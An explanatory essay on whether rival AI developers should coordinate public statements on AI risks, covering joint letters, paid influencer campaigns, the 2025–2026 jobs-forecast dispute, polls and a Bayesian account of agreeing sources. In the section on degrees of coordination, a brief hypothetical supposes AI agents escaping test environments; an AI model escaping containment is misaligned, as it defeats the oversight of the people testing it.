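# Should AI developers coordinate what they tell the public about risks and benefits?

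## What it means for rival companies to coordinate a public message

Coordinated messaging means rival companies deciding together, openly or privately, what each will or won't say in public. Nuclear power, pharmaceutical and internet companies have all had to choose whether to do this. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, now face the same choice because they tell the public and governments different things about what their technology will do and how dangerous it is.

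The best-known AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also build similar models. Most of what outsiders hear from the industry comes from a few people: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk, Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) compares their views and shows that they disagreed even on whether to slow down together. Amodei wanted a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg wanted each company to manage its own safety, and Huang thought market forces were already taking care of safety.

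AI companies speak to several audiences at once. Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council in September 2026. MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI was running retro-style advertisements to make its brand better known before a possible stock market listing, so its audience included both customers and investors. The general public is the hardest to win over. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) cites a poll in which a majority of Americans saw AI as bad for society. A chief executive's statement reaches all these audiences, and they want different things from it. A warning that a model is dangerous, for example, may persuade a senator to regulate it and convince an investor that it is powerful.

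The subjects also vary. Executives talk about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a pandemic or a loss of human control over AI systems. They also talk about jobs, timelines (how soon AI will reach some level of ability), and benefits such as better medical care and faster economic growth. Some of what they say concerns facts a company can measure, such as whether its model can break into a computer network. The rest is forecast or opinion, on which honest experts may well disagree.

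### Five degrees of coordination

Rivals can coordinate a little or a lot. It helps to separate five degrees.

1. Shared definitions and data. The companies agree on what terms mean and exchange facts, and each draws its own conclusions. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta had joined the year before, announced an agreement among companies to share information about AI threats and vulnerabilities.
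2. An open joint statement. Several companies or their leaders sign one text. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman did so in June 2026, according to The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons* (2026), to support rules that would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.
3. Common talking points. Speakers who look separate work from the same brief. More than 80 influencers on the platform X probably took payment to promote similar articles favourable to the AI industry, by the account in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*
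4. Pooled advertising. Companies or their backers pay into one organisation, which runs the campaign under its own name. The nonprofit Build American AI, the subject of Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, promotes data centres in this way.
5. Agreed silence. Rivals settle that none of them will discuss some subject. A hypothetical example would be two companies agreeing that neither will publish the occasions on which its AI agents escaped from a test environment.

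The arguments for and against change with the degree of coordination, mainly because it affects how much each company can still use its own judgement and whether the audience can see that the companies agreed.

Shared definitions leave companies the most room to judge the risks for themselves. If one company counts every blocked attack as an "incident" and another counts only the successful ones, nobody can compare their totals until they agree on a definition. The Frontier Model Forum has done a good deal of this work. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) maps the routes by which a model might contribute to severe harm, and its brief on biological safety tests sorts those tests by method and domain, aiming to build a preliminary consensus among experts from member companies and outside.

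Definitions can involve judgements, though. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) pointed out that how much an incident-reporting scheme covers depends on its threshold. In October 2026 Anthropic drew criticism for an AI safety bill that defined a catastrophic incident as one causing 50 deaths or more, although Curi noted that state laws in California and elsewhere contain similar provisions. If several rivals had chosen that number together, the public would have received a shared opinion about how much harm is a catastrophe, presented as a technical definition.

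An open joint statement goes further because the companies share a conclusion. Readers can see who signed and take that into account, but the text can contain only what every signatory will accept. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. Sabin (2026) observed in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. The consumer group Public Citizen accused them of hypocrisy because the industry had earlier blocked regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026).

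People who sign a common text can show some of the variety in their views by adding their own comments. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. Seventy-six comments, each made in a personal capacity, appear beneath the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will matter as much as electricity, society should be deliberate about introducing it. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The comments show that signatories had different reasons for supporting the same request, which readers could not have learned from the request alone.

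Common talking points hide the agreement behind them. The audience hears many voices without knowing that they share a script, and so counts one opinion many times. In the influencer campaigns that Model Republic traced, the articles ranged from defences of chip sales to China to attacks on "AI doomers", and most of the posts gave no sign of sponsorship. One was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Model Republic infers that the influencers were paid, and describes this as likely rather than certain. A carefully prepared explanation may be clearer than an improvised one, which is a modest defence of shared talking points but not a reason to hide who prepared them.

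The economic argument for pooled advertising is stronger. Explaining a new technology to millions of people is expensive, and the whole industry gains if people understand it, so each company has a reason to leave the expense to the others. A common fund addresses this by sharing the expense. But the advertisements carry the fund's name instead of its donors' names. Build American AI, which began one post with "Data centers are not evil", does not have to report its donors and has said it holds $50 million in cash reserves, according to Ecarma.

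Pooling money does not guarantee a consistent message. The network around Build American AI includes one super PAC to back Democrats and another to back Republicans. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns from groups of this kind in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. The funders were consistent about which lawmakers would suit them, but their advertisements gave voters conflicting messages. One recommended a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another recommended a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

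When companies agree to stay silent, the public has no statement to examine or discount. That is a strong objection except in cases such as an unrepaired security flaw, where publishing the details would help attackers and a short delay protects people while engineers fix it. One company's silence can do damage even without an agreement. Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September 2026 without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites, and the company informed officials on October 8. "They were hiding the ball," an official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Anthropic made this decision alone, and a rival that learned of the incidents was still free to mention them, a check that an agreement to stay silent would remove.

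### Agreed speech, agreed conduct and independent agreement

Rival companies can agree on what to say, agree on what to do, or happen to say the same thing because the evidence supports it. These cases need separate arguments, but people often confuse them.

The best-developed case for cooperation between AI companies concerns conduct. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe safety as a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them test carefully, but careful testing takes time and money, and a company that does it while its rivals do not may lose the advantage of being first. So companies cut corners even though none of them wants to. Askell and her colleagues argue that cooperation is more likely when companies trust one another, all stand to gain from cooperating, lose little if they cooperate and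 others don't, gain little if they don't cooperate and others do, and all lose badly if cooperation fails. One of their four strategies for encouraging cooperation concerns speech, namely correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development. The other three are joint research, more outside oversight and stronger incentives to meet safety standards.

Companies can coordinate their actions without agreeing on a public message. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Huamani reported, and they could honour that promise while disagreeing in public about how large the danger is. The August letter on cyber defence, by contrast, contained agreed words but no agreed action. There is also a collective action argument for coordinating speech. A company that admits a danger alone may lose customers to rivals that keep quiet, and an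 agreement that all will admit it removes that disadvantage. This argument supports agreeing to disclose a danger, but not agreeing on how alarming or reassuring the disclosure should be.

Companies can say the same thing publicly without coordinating. Suppose two companies test their own models separately, both find that the models can discover serious software flaws, and both publish the result. An outsider cannot distinguish their statements from a rehearsed line by the wording alone, and has to check whether each company published its evidence, held the view before its rival spoke, and gave its own reasons. Real cases are often mixed. When Amodei published an essay proposing a slowdown in September 2026, Musk reposted it with the words "Dario is right". Musk had been voicing similar fears for years, so the essay explains the timing of his endorsement but probably not the opinion behind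 it.

Whether companies agree or act alone also matters in law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit that subscribers brought against the four AI companies that month. The subscribers accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down or may petition the government, but they object to rivals agreeing to slow down.

### The two opposing cases

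The case for a common message starts with the harm that contradictory messages do. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay, blames a "cacophony of coded language, contradictory views and provocative policy demands" for weakening society's ability to deal with AI. Contradictory messages also let policymakers choose the view that suits them. In September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described a capital split between going at full speed and hitting the brakes. Politicians on either side could quote a technology executive. Amodei and Altman were calling for restraint, while *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Huang was calling the worries "made up".

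The case against coordination starts with the rivals' shared interest in making money, which leads listeners to question their motives when they agree. After Anthropic and OpenAI had both declared their own models dangerous, ABC News asked in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) what the companies had to gain, and gave their coming stock market listings as part of the answer. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the companies' heavy spending, rather than safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley feared collusion if the companies received an exemption from antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain competition. Critics also distrust reassuring messages. Branch (2026), in *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz*, argues that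 the industry treats its accountability problem as a public relations problem.

A warning can be true even if the motives behind it are suspect. In response to the ABC News story, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A company has to give something up to pause training, but not to make a speech. Still, outsiders can weigh such replies only if they can check them, and a common message alone gives them nothing to check.

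### Consistency and credibility

The two cases concern different qualities, consistency and credibility. Consistency is the degree to which different speakers, or one speaker at different times, say the same thing. Anyone can judge it by comparing their statements. Credibility is the degree to which listeners have reason to believe a speaker, and do. It depends on things outside the statements, such as the speaker's record, interests and evidence. The definition includes both conditions because people can trust a speaker who has given them no reason to, or ignore one who has.

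Statements can also seem inconsistent when they aren't. Lawmakers complained to Curi that AI executives swing between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Some executives may really be contradicting themselves, taking one tone with investors and another at a Senate hearing. But a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, and a speaker who describes both the benefits and the drawbacks is giving what researchers call a two-sided message. *Pacing the Frontier* opens this way, with the hope of a dramatically better future and a warning that nothing guarantees it. A coordinated campaign that covered only the benefits or only the risks would be easier to follow but would leave the public less informed.

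Consistency and credibility can rise together, as when separate laboratories publish matching results along with the tests behind them. But eighty influencers repeating the same line lose their credibility when someone discovers they were paid to say it, however consistent they are. A company that breaks with its rivals to admit a fault makes the industry's message less consistent, but may well make itself easier to believe. Cases of both kinds from nuclear power, medicines, the internet and AI show when a common message helps and when it backfires.

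## AI leaders contradict one another in public, 2025–2026

The dispute over jobs is the easiest of AI leaders' many disagreements to check, because several of them gave numbers and dates, and governments publish employment figures every month.

### The dispute over office jobs

The dispute began on May 28, 2025, with an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect. His forecast was specific about the effects and timing, but "could" leaves unclear how likely he thought it was.

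Jensen Huang of Nvidia responded two weeks later at a technology fair in Paris, saying he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Fortune, 2025). He objected partly to Amodei's motives, and took Amodei to be claiming that only Anthropic could be trusted with such a dangerous technology, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Huang disputes Anthropic CEO's claim*. Anthropic replied that Amodei had not said this, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*.

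Huang gave his reasons a month later, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025). He said Amodei would be right if people had no new ideas about what to do, because more productive companies would then need fewer workers. But he thought history showed that people who can do more find more to do. Farm machinery, for example, did not leave everybody without work. Huang accepted that some people would lose their jobs but predicted more jobs overall. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, replied that companies building the technology were obliged to be open about its economic effects.

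Both men expect AI to change office work radically. They disagree about whether demand for human work will grow fast enough to make up for what AI takes over. In an example Amodei later used, AI automates 90% of a job and the workers spend all their time on the other 10%. Each worker then produces ten times as much. If customers want ten times as much, the company still needs all its workers, but if they want only twice as much, it needs a fifth of them. Economists call the hopeful case the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient.

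Amodei worries that AI may learn both the new work and the old. In a January 2026 essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if progress continued at its current pace, AI would be better than people "at essentially everything" within a few years. Then extra demand wouldn't protect workers, because companies could meet it with more AI.

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft told the Financial Times that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Fortune (2026) told readers that law and business graduates had 18 months before they were "out of luck", although automating most of an accountant's tasks is not the same as eliminating the accountant's job.

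In the last week of May 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to contradict each other. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a conference in Sydney that AI would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse" and had eliminated fewer white-collar jobs than he had feared (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*, 2026). Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described the companies as warring camps. But the two positions are closer than they sound, because someone who puts the chance of mass unemployment at 15% could call it both unlikely and a real possibility.

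Huang's tone had meanwhile hardened. Early that May, he called the idea that AI would eliminate half of entry-level jobs "ridiculous" and blamed chief executives with a "God complex" (Fortune, 2026). He also estimated that AI had already created more than half a million jobs. In July, he argued that a job's purpose involves many tasks, so AI can take over some of them without eliminating the job (Fortune, 2026).

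Employment figures have so far supported Huang and Altman more than Amodei. US unemployment stood at 4.2% in June 2026, and some of the evidence most awkward for Amodei came from his own company. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics. McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude to workers whose jobs contain few. Unemployment had not worsened in the first group relative to the second, and he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

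McCrory also noted that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anthropic had reported suggestive evidence of this in a study that March. A graduate who never gets a first job as a paralegal does not appear in the figures as an unemployed paralegal, so comparisons between occupations could miss the people Amodei was worried about. His forecast also extends to 2030, so the figures rule out only its fastest version.

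Suleyman's deadline falls between February and August 2027. McCrory pointed out that Claude did not handle every task in any occupation on the US Labor Department's list, but Suleyman's claim was only about most tasks. Cost may matter as much as ability. Axios reported that Microsoft itself was giving up some of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, apparently because they were expensive.

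Huang predicted more jobs without giving a number or date, so no single statistic can refute his prediction. Axios reported in May 2026 that openings for software engineers on the jobs site Indeed had risen by more than 18% in a year while openings overall fell by 4.3%, which fits his view. Meta's decision to lay off nearly 8,000 people seems to fit Amodei's view. But Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any job cuts.

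### Leaders who changed their own message

Some of the contradictions were between statements by the same person. After repeating his warning about white-collar jobs in January 2026, Amodei appeared on May 5 with JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services. There he cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases demand for it, to offer a more reassuring view of AI's effect on work. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggested that new evidence might have changed his mind, or that the earlier warning might have become too damaging for a company fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

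A month later Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss whatever anyone did. He said he had been trying to help policymakers and companies prepare, and had no wish to be a "prophet of doom". He had not withdrawn the warning at the May briefing, where he also said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption". But he stressed the hopeful half of his view to an audience interested in finance and the worrying half to readers interested in policy, so anyone who encountered only one would have misjudged what he thought.

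Like McCrory's findings in July, a study Anthropic published in January fit poorly with its chief executive's forecasts. The study examined a sample from 2 million conversations with Claude, and Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasted it with those forecasts. A company that enforced one message internally might have held such work back. McCrory's willingness to contradict his boss is a reason to take his data seriously, though a reassuring result also helps a company that sells to employers.

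Altman has changed his message over a longer period. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, compared leading companies' statements about those risks and quoted Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". In 2023 he urged the US Senate to adopt federal licensing and outside audits, but by May 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. That objection was about the harm regulation would do, and it doesn't show whether he thought the danger had shrunk. By September 2026 he was calling for restraint again.

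His reversal on jobs is easier to assess because he gave an explanation that listeners can check against the employment figures. According to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), he told the Sydney conference that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, and named entry-level office work as an example.

By the summer of 2026 several leaders had begun to talk about AI creating jobs. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, listed Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon's Andy Jassy among them. A survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon found the same shift among chief executives generally. The share who expected investment in AI to cause large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. David Autor, an economist at MIT, suggested that technology leaders had noticed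 that the labour market was changing more slowly than they expected, and that they might also have realised it is bad business to say your great new product will wreck the economy. Shared evidence and commercial pressure would explain this convergence without any coordinated messaging.

### Lehane's call for more responsible talk

Federal charges allege that a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco early on April 10, 2026, and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nobody was injured. A week later, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, had responded to the attack in the San Francisco Standard. He said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that voicing such ideas had consequences.

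Lehane could have been asking for accuracy, optimism or a uniform message. Some of his remarks suggest he wanted accuracy. He criticised both "doomers" and people who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes, and he complained about extreme predictions that had not come true. But he had already chosen a conclusion instead of leaving it to the evidence. He said the industry's job was to explain why AI was "going to be really good" for people, their families and society. This was consistent with the "AI populist" agenda he had published for OpenAI in January, which described AI as "a basic right", according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*.

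In his reported remarks, he did not ask rival companies to agree on a text or a forecast. He probably wanted the whole industry to be more optimistic, but not beyond what people would believe.

Altman, Lehane's chief executive, took a different line on the same attack. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) reports that he wrote that the fear and anxiety about AI were justified, though NonZero Newsletter noted that he also reflected on "the power of words and narratives". In Sydney the following month, he defended thinking out loud and said he would rather OpenAI were too transparent and occasionally wrong.

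The attack is weak support for Lehane's argument. One suspect's motives can't show how executives' words affect the public, and this suspect had written about human extinction, which many people outside the companies also discuss. Happier forecasts about office jobs would not have answered that fear. Critics also said that AI leaders had spread much of the alarm themselves. *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece by an outside contributor to Capital Brief, recalled Altman's remark in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". A calmer tone would also not resolve the contradiction that Zalmanson alleged in *The Double Language of the AI Race*, that the companies ask people to believe both that the danger is real and that nobody outside needs to control it.

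### Confusion, selective quotation and the cost of candour

Contradictory forecasts make it hard to plan, which is a better argument for coordination than Lehane's. A student deciding in the spring of 2026 whether to train as an accountant could have heard from Suleyman that AI would automate most accounting tasks by the summer of 2027, and from Huang that there would be more jobs. Axios complained that the leading labs' mixture of hype and doom made it nearly impossible for anyone to know what was coming. Some of this confusion comes from wording, because the leaders were variously forecasting the automation of tasks, the loss of entry-level jobs and the total number of jobs. With a shared vocabulary, the student would have seen that some of their forecasts were compatible.

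Axios' *Behind the Curtain* offers some evidence on whether politicians quote selectively. It collected reactions in Congress after an Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a moratorium on data centres, was convening a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. Both saw the warning as support for something they already wanted. But Senator Ted Cruz, a prominent advocate of beating China in the AI race, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and accepted the need for guardrails, so the warnings also reached someone with reasons to resist them. No politician in these reactions used one company's reassurance to dismiss another's warning, the abuse that a common message would prevent.

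A company that speaks plainly about AI's risks may be penalized if its competitors don't do the same. In 2025, other leading AI executives told Axios only in private that they shared Amodei's concern about jobs. In an online forum discussion of AI risk, participants considered what might happen if OpenAI announced a 10% chance that its future AI would kill more than a billion people, while Meta kept dismissing such talk as fearmongering. One participant expected OpenAI to lose a lot of business because its customers would worry about their own image, and thought regulators might scrutinize OpenAI more than Meta. The suggested remedy was for the companies to publish their risk estimates at the same time.

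Another participant doubted that the penalty was so large. Amodei had reportedly put the chance of AI ending civilisation at about 25%, and Anthropic had suffered no obvious commercial harm. One reason, judging by the jobs dispute, may be that employers take a prediction that AI will replace office staff as a sign that the product works, even though it frightens employees. Angelo said such statements may help justify AI companies' valuations. Autor's remark about bad business supports the opposite view, so the penalty probably depends on the audience and on which danger the company admits.

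Publishing risk estimates simultaneously would only partly remove the incentive to understate them. A company that admits a 10% risk looks worse beside a rival that admits nothing than beside rivals that publish 5% and 15%. But the company with the highest figure would still stand out, so every company would have a reason to lower its estimate. The estimates would be most informative if each company made its own and saw the others only on the day of publication. Most frontier AI companies would also need to take part, and forum participants recognised that antitrust law might be an obstacle.

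Nobody in the jobs dispute has proposed that AI companies all say exactly the same thing. Lehane wanted a change of tone. The forum proposal would set a shared date but let each company give its own estimate. Amodei wanted other companies to be more frank and to share data. He hoped that Anthropic's published index of how people use Claude at work would prompt its rivals to release similar information.

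### Polls on AI in 2026

If contradictory messages confuse people or make them distrustful, surveys might show it. Between June 22 and 28, 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected it to increase the number, according to the center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs*.

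NBC News (2026) had earlier polled 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. It found that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse ratings in the poll, Fortune (2026) reported. Voters thought by 57% to 34% that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and they trusted neither party to deal with AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

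Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, accused the industry of alienating people by alternating between fearmongering and out-of-touch outbursts. The timing of the rise in public concern fits this explanation poorly. In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. That share has since grown, but Pew Research Center (2026) pointed out that most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years. That was well before Amodei and Huang began arguing about jobs. Between June 2025 and June 2026, when their argument was at its height, the overall share rose only from 50% to 52%, which sampling error could explain.

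Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose steadily from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. But employers in occupations exposed to AI have also been slower to hire this age group, so young adults may be responding to their own search for work.

Answers to the jobs question also show little sign of confusion. Confused people would probably say they weren't sure, but the share who said so fell from 16% to 14% over the two years. Americans moved towards Amodei's view, while the share who agreed with Huang that there would be more jobs did not grow. Amodei's warnings might have persuaded them, but so might news of layoffs or their own experience of using AI.

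Polls cannot separate these causes, because all respondents had lived through the same layoffs, product launches and headlines. To isolate the effect of contradiction, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read conflicting or matching statements, as some have done. These figures also measure attitudes to AI, which are a poor guide to whether people believe AI developers. For example, someone may fear AI because they believe Amodei's warnings or because they distrust everyone in the industry.

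Contradiction may not be the companies' main difficulty, because the public would still be suspicious if they all agreed. Axios argued that almost every version of their pitch sounds suspicious. When they promise that today's AI will transform people's lives, many listeners consider their own experience and wonder why the companies are so excited. When they warn that tomorrow's AI will be far more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it.

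### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

One argument against coordination is that the leaders disagree because nobody knows the answer. In its June 2026 policy framework on jobs, Anthropic (2026) said it could not confidently forecast where AI would be even a few years later. It cited economic models whose predictions range from modest productivity growth to output doubling while wages collapse. It planned for three scenarios instead of choosing one prediction, with unemployment at about 5% in the first and 10% in the second. A common message would have to settle on one part of that range or be too vague to help anyone.

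If the companies had all adopted Amodei's forecast in the summer of 2025, they would all have had to explain an unemployment rate of 4.2% a year later. Agreeing on Huang's would have meant reassuring young people just as hiring was slowing. Because the companies disagreed, each forecast had a well-informed critic with a reason to test it, and Altman could admit his mistake without contradicting a shared position.

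This defence works only if the leaders are giving their honest estimates, and each of them has a business to protect. Huang's company profits when AI spreads quickly. Amodei's warnings advertise the power of what he sells, though he also floated a tax on AI companies' revenue that he said was "not in my economic interest". The public also can't learn how uncertain the experts are from a quarrel in which one leader calls a forecast "ridiculous" but offers no figure to compare with Amodei's 10% to 20%. Amodei, Suleyman and Huang could keep their different views but agree to each state which jobs they expect to disappear, by what date and with what probability. Anyone could then score their forecasts as the dates passed.

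## How people judge sources that agree, disagree or admit risks

Most listeners can't check a forecast about AI until the forecast date arrives, so they look at who else is saying the same thing. How much that agreement should count depends on source independence, the degree to which each speaker reached the claim without copying the others or coordinating with them.

### What four warnings are worth

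Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real. Four companies investigate it, and each warns the public with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't. A warning is therefore twice as likely if the danger is real. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much one warning should change the listener's estimate.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds:

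odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. One warning doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a chance of 33%. If the companies are independent, each further warning doubles the odds again. Four warnings therefore multiply the original odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which gives 16 to 4, a chance of 80%.

Now suppose three companies warn and the fourth looks into the danger but does not. The fourth company would decline to warn with probability 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of one third. The combined ratio is 8 × 1/3, or about 2.67. The odds become 2.67 to 4, so the listener now puts the probability that the danger is real at 40%.

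Finally, suppose all four warn, but the listener thinks it 50% likely that they are following a script they would have issued whatever the truth. With a script, four warnings are certain. Without one, the probability of four warnings is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 if the danger is real and 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 if it isn't. The listener has to average the two possibilities:

- If the danger is real: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4096 = 0.705
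- If it isn't: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0256 = 0.513

Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.37, which raises the listener's belief from 20% to about 26%. The listener has learned mostly about the script, whose probability has risen from 50% to 91%.

Much milder suspicion also weakens unanimous warnings. If a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that four sources are following a script regardless of the evidence, their four warnings leave the listener 49% sure that the risk is real, instead of 80%. At a 17% chance, four warnings are no more convincing than three warnings and one dissent. A listener more suspicious than that should find the split more alarming, because the dissent shows that there is no script and the other three warnings count in full.

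These figures assume that the listener knows how often companies warn rightly and wrongly, which nobody knows for real AI companies. They also assume that the script always produces warnings. If the listener instead suspected a script that always reassures, the four warnings could not have come from it, and the listener's belief would return to 80%. The effect of the warnings therefore depends on what listeners think the companies want them to believe. This is unusually hard to guess with AI, because a warning can frighten customers or advertise the product.

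A script may also reflect an honest pooled judgement. Suppose the companies compare their findings in private and warn together whenever at least three of the four would have warned alone. They would issue a joint warning with probability 0.82 if the danger is real and 0.18 if it isn't, so the warning raises a listener's belief to 53%. This is lower than 80% because the listener can't tell whether all four companies agreed or one disagreed. Publishing the four separate findings would remove that uncertainty. A listener who can't tell whether four warnings came from honest pooling or independent decisions, and thinks the two equally likely, should reach 60%.

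| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the danger |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 2 | 33% |
| Three independent warnings and one refusal to warn | 2.67 | 40% |
| Four independent warnings | 16 | 80% |
| Four warnings, 10% chance of an empty script | 3.8 | 49% |
| Four warnings, 50% chance of an empty script | 1.37 | 26% |
| Four warnings, 50% chance of honest pooling | 6 | 60% |

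In this calculation, warnings are independent only if a listener who already knows whether the danger is real would learn nothing from one company's warning about whether another will warn. Companies can fail this condition without discussing their messages. For example, if all four rely on the same faulty test, they will all be wrong together.

### When one more voice lowers confidence

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated how a shared fault of this kind affects a long run of agreement. They imagine an archaeologist who digs up a Roman pot in Britain and wants to know whether it was made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the archaeologist repeats it. But 1% of pots came from workshops that added the element, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

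The first few positive results make it more likely that the pot is British, and the probability peaks at about 95% after five in a row. But an unadulterated British pot should fail the test now and then, so as the run continues, the most likely explanation becomes that the pot is adulterated. The test can't show where an adulterated pot was made, so the probability that it is British falls back towards 50%.

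Gunn and colleagues applied the same reasoning to police line-ups. Using error rates from earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In a badly run line-up, where the suspect stands out, witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If one line-up in a hundred is bad, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If only one in ten thousand is bad, confidence in guilt is still highest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

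They found a precedent in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. The reason in the Talmud is that judges had to wait overnight in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Presumably, if every judge already favoured conviction, none was likely to find any.

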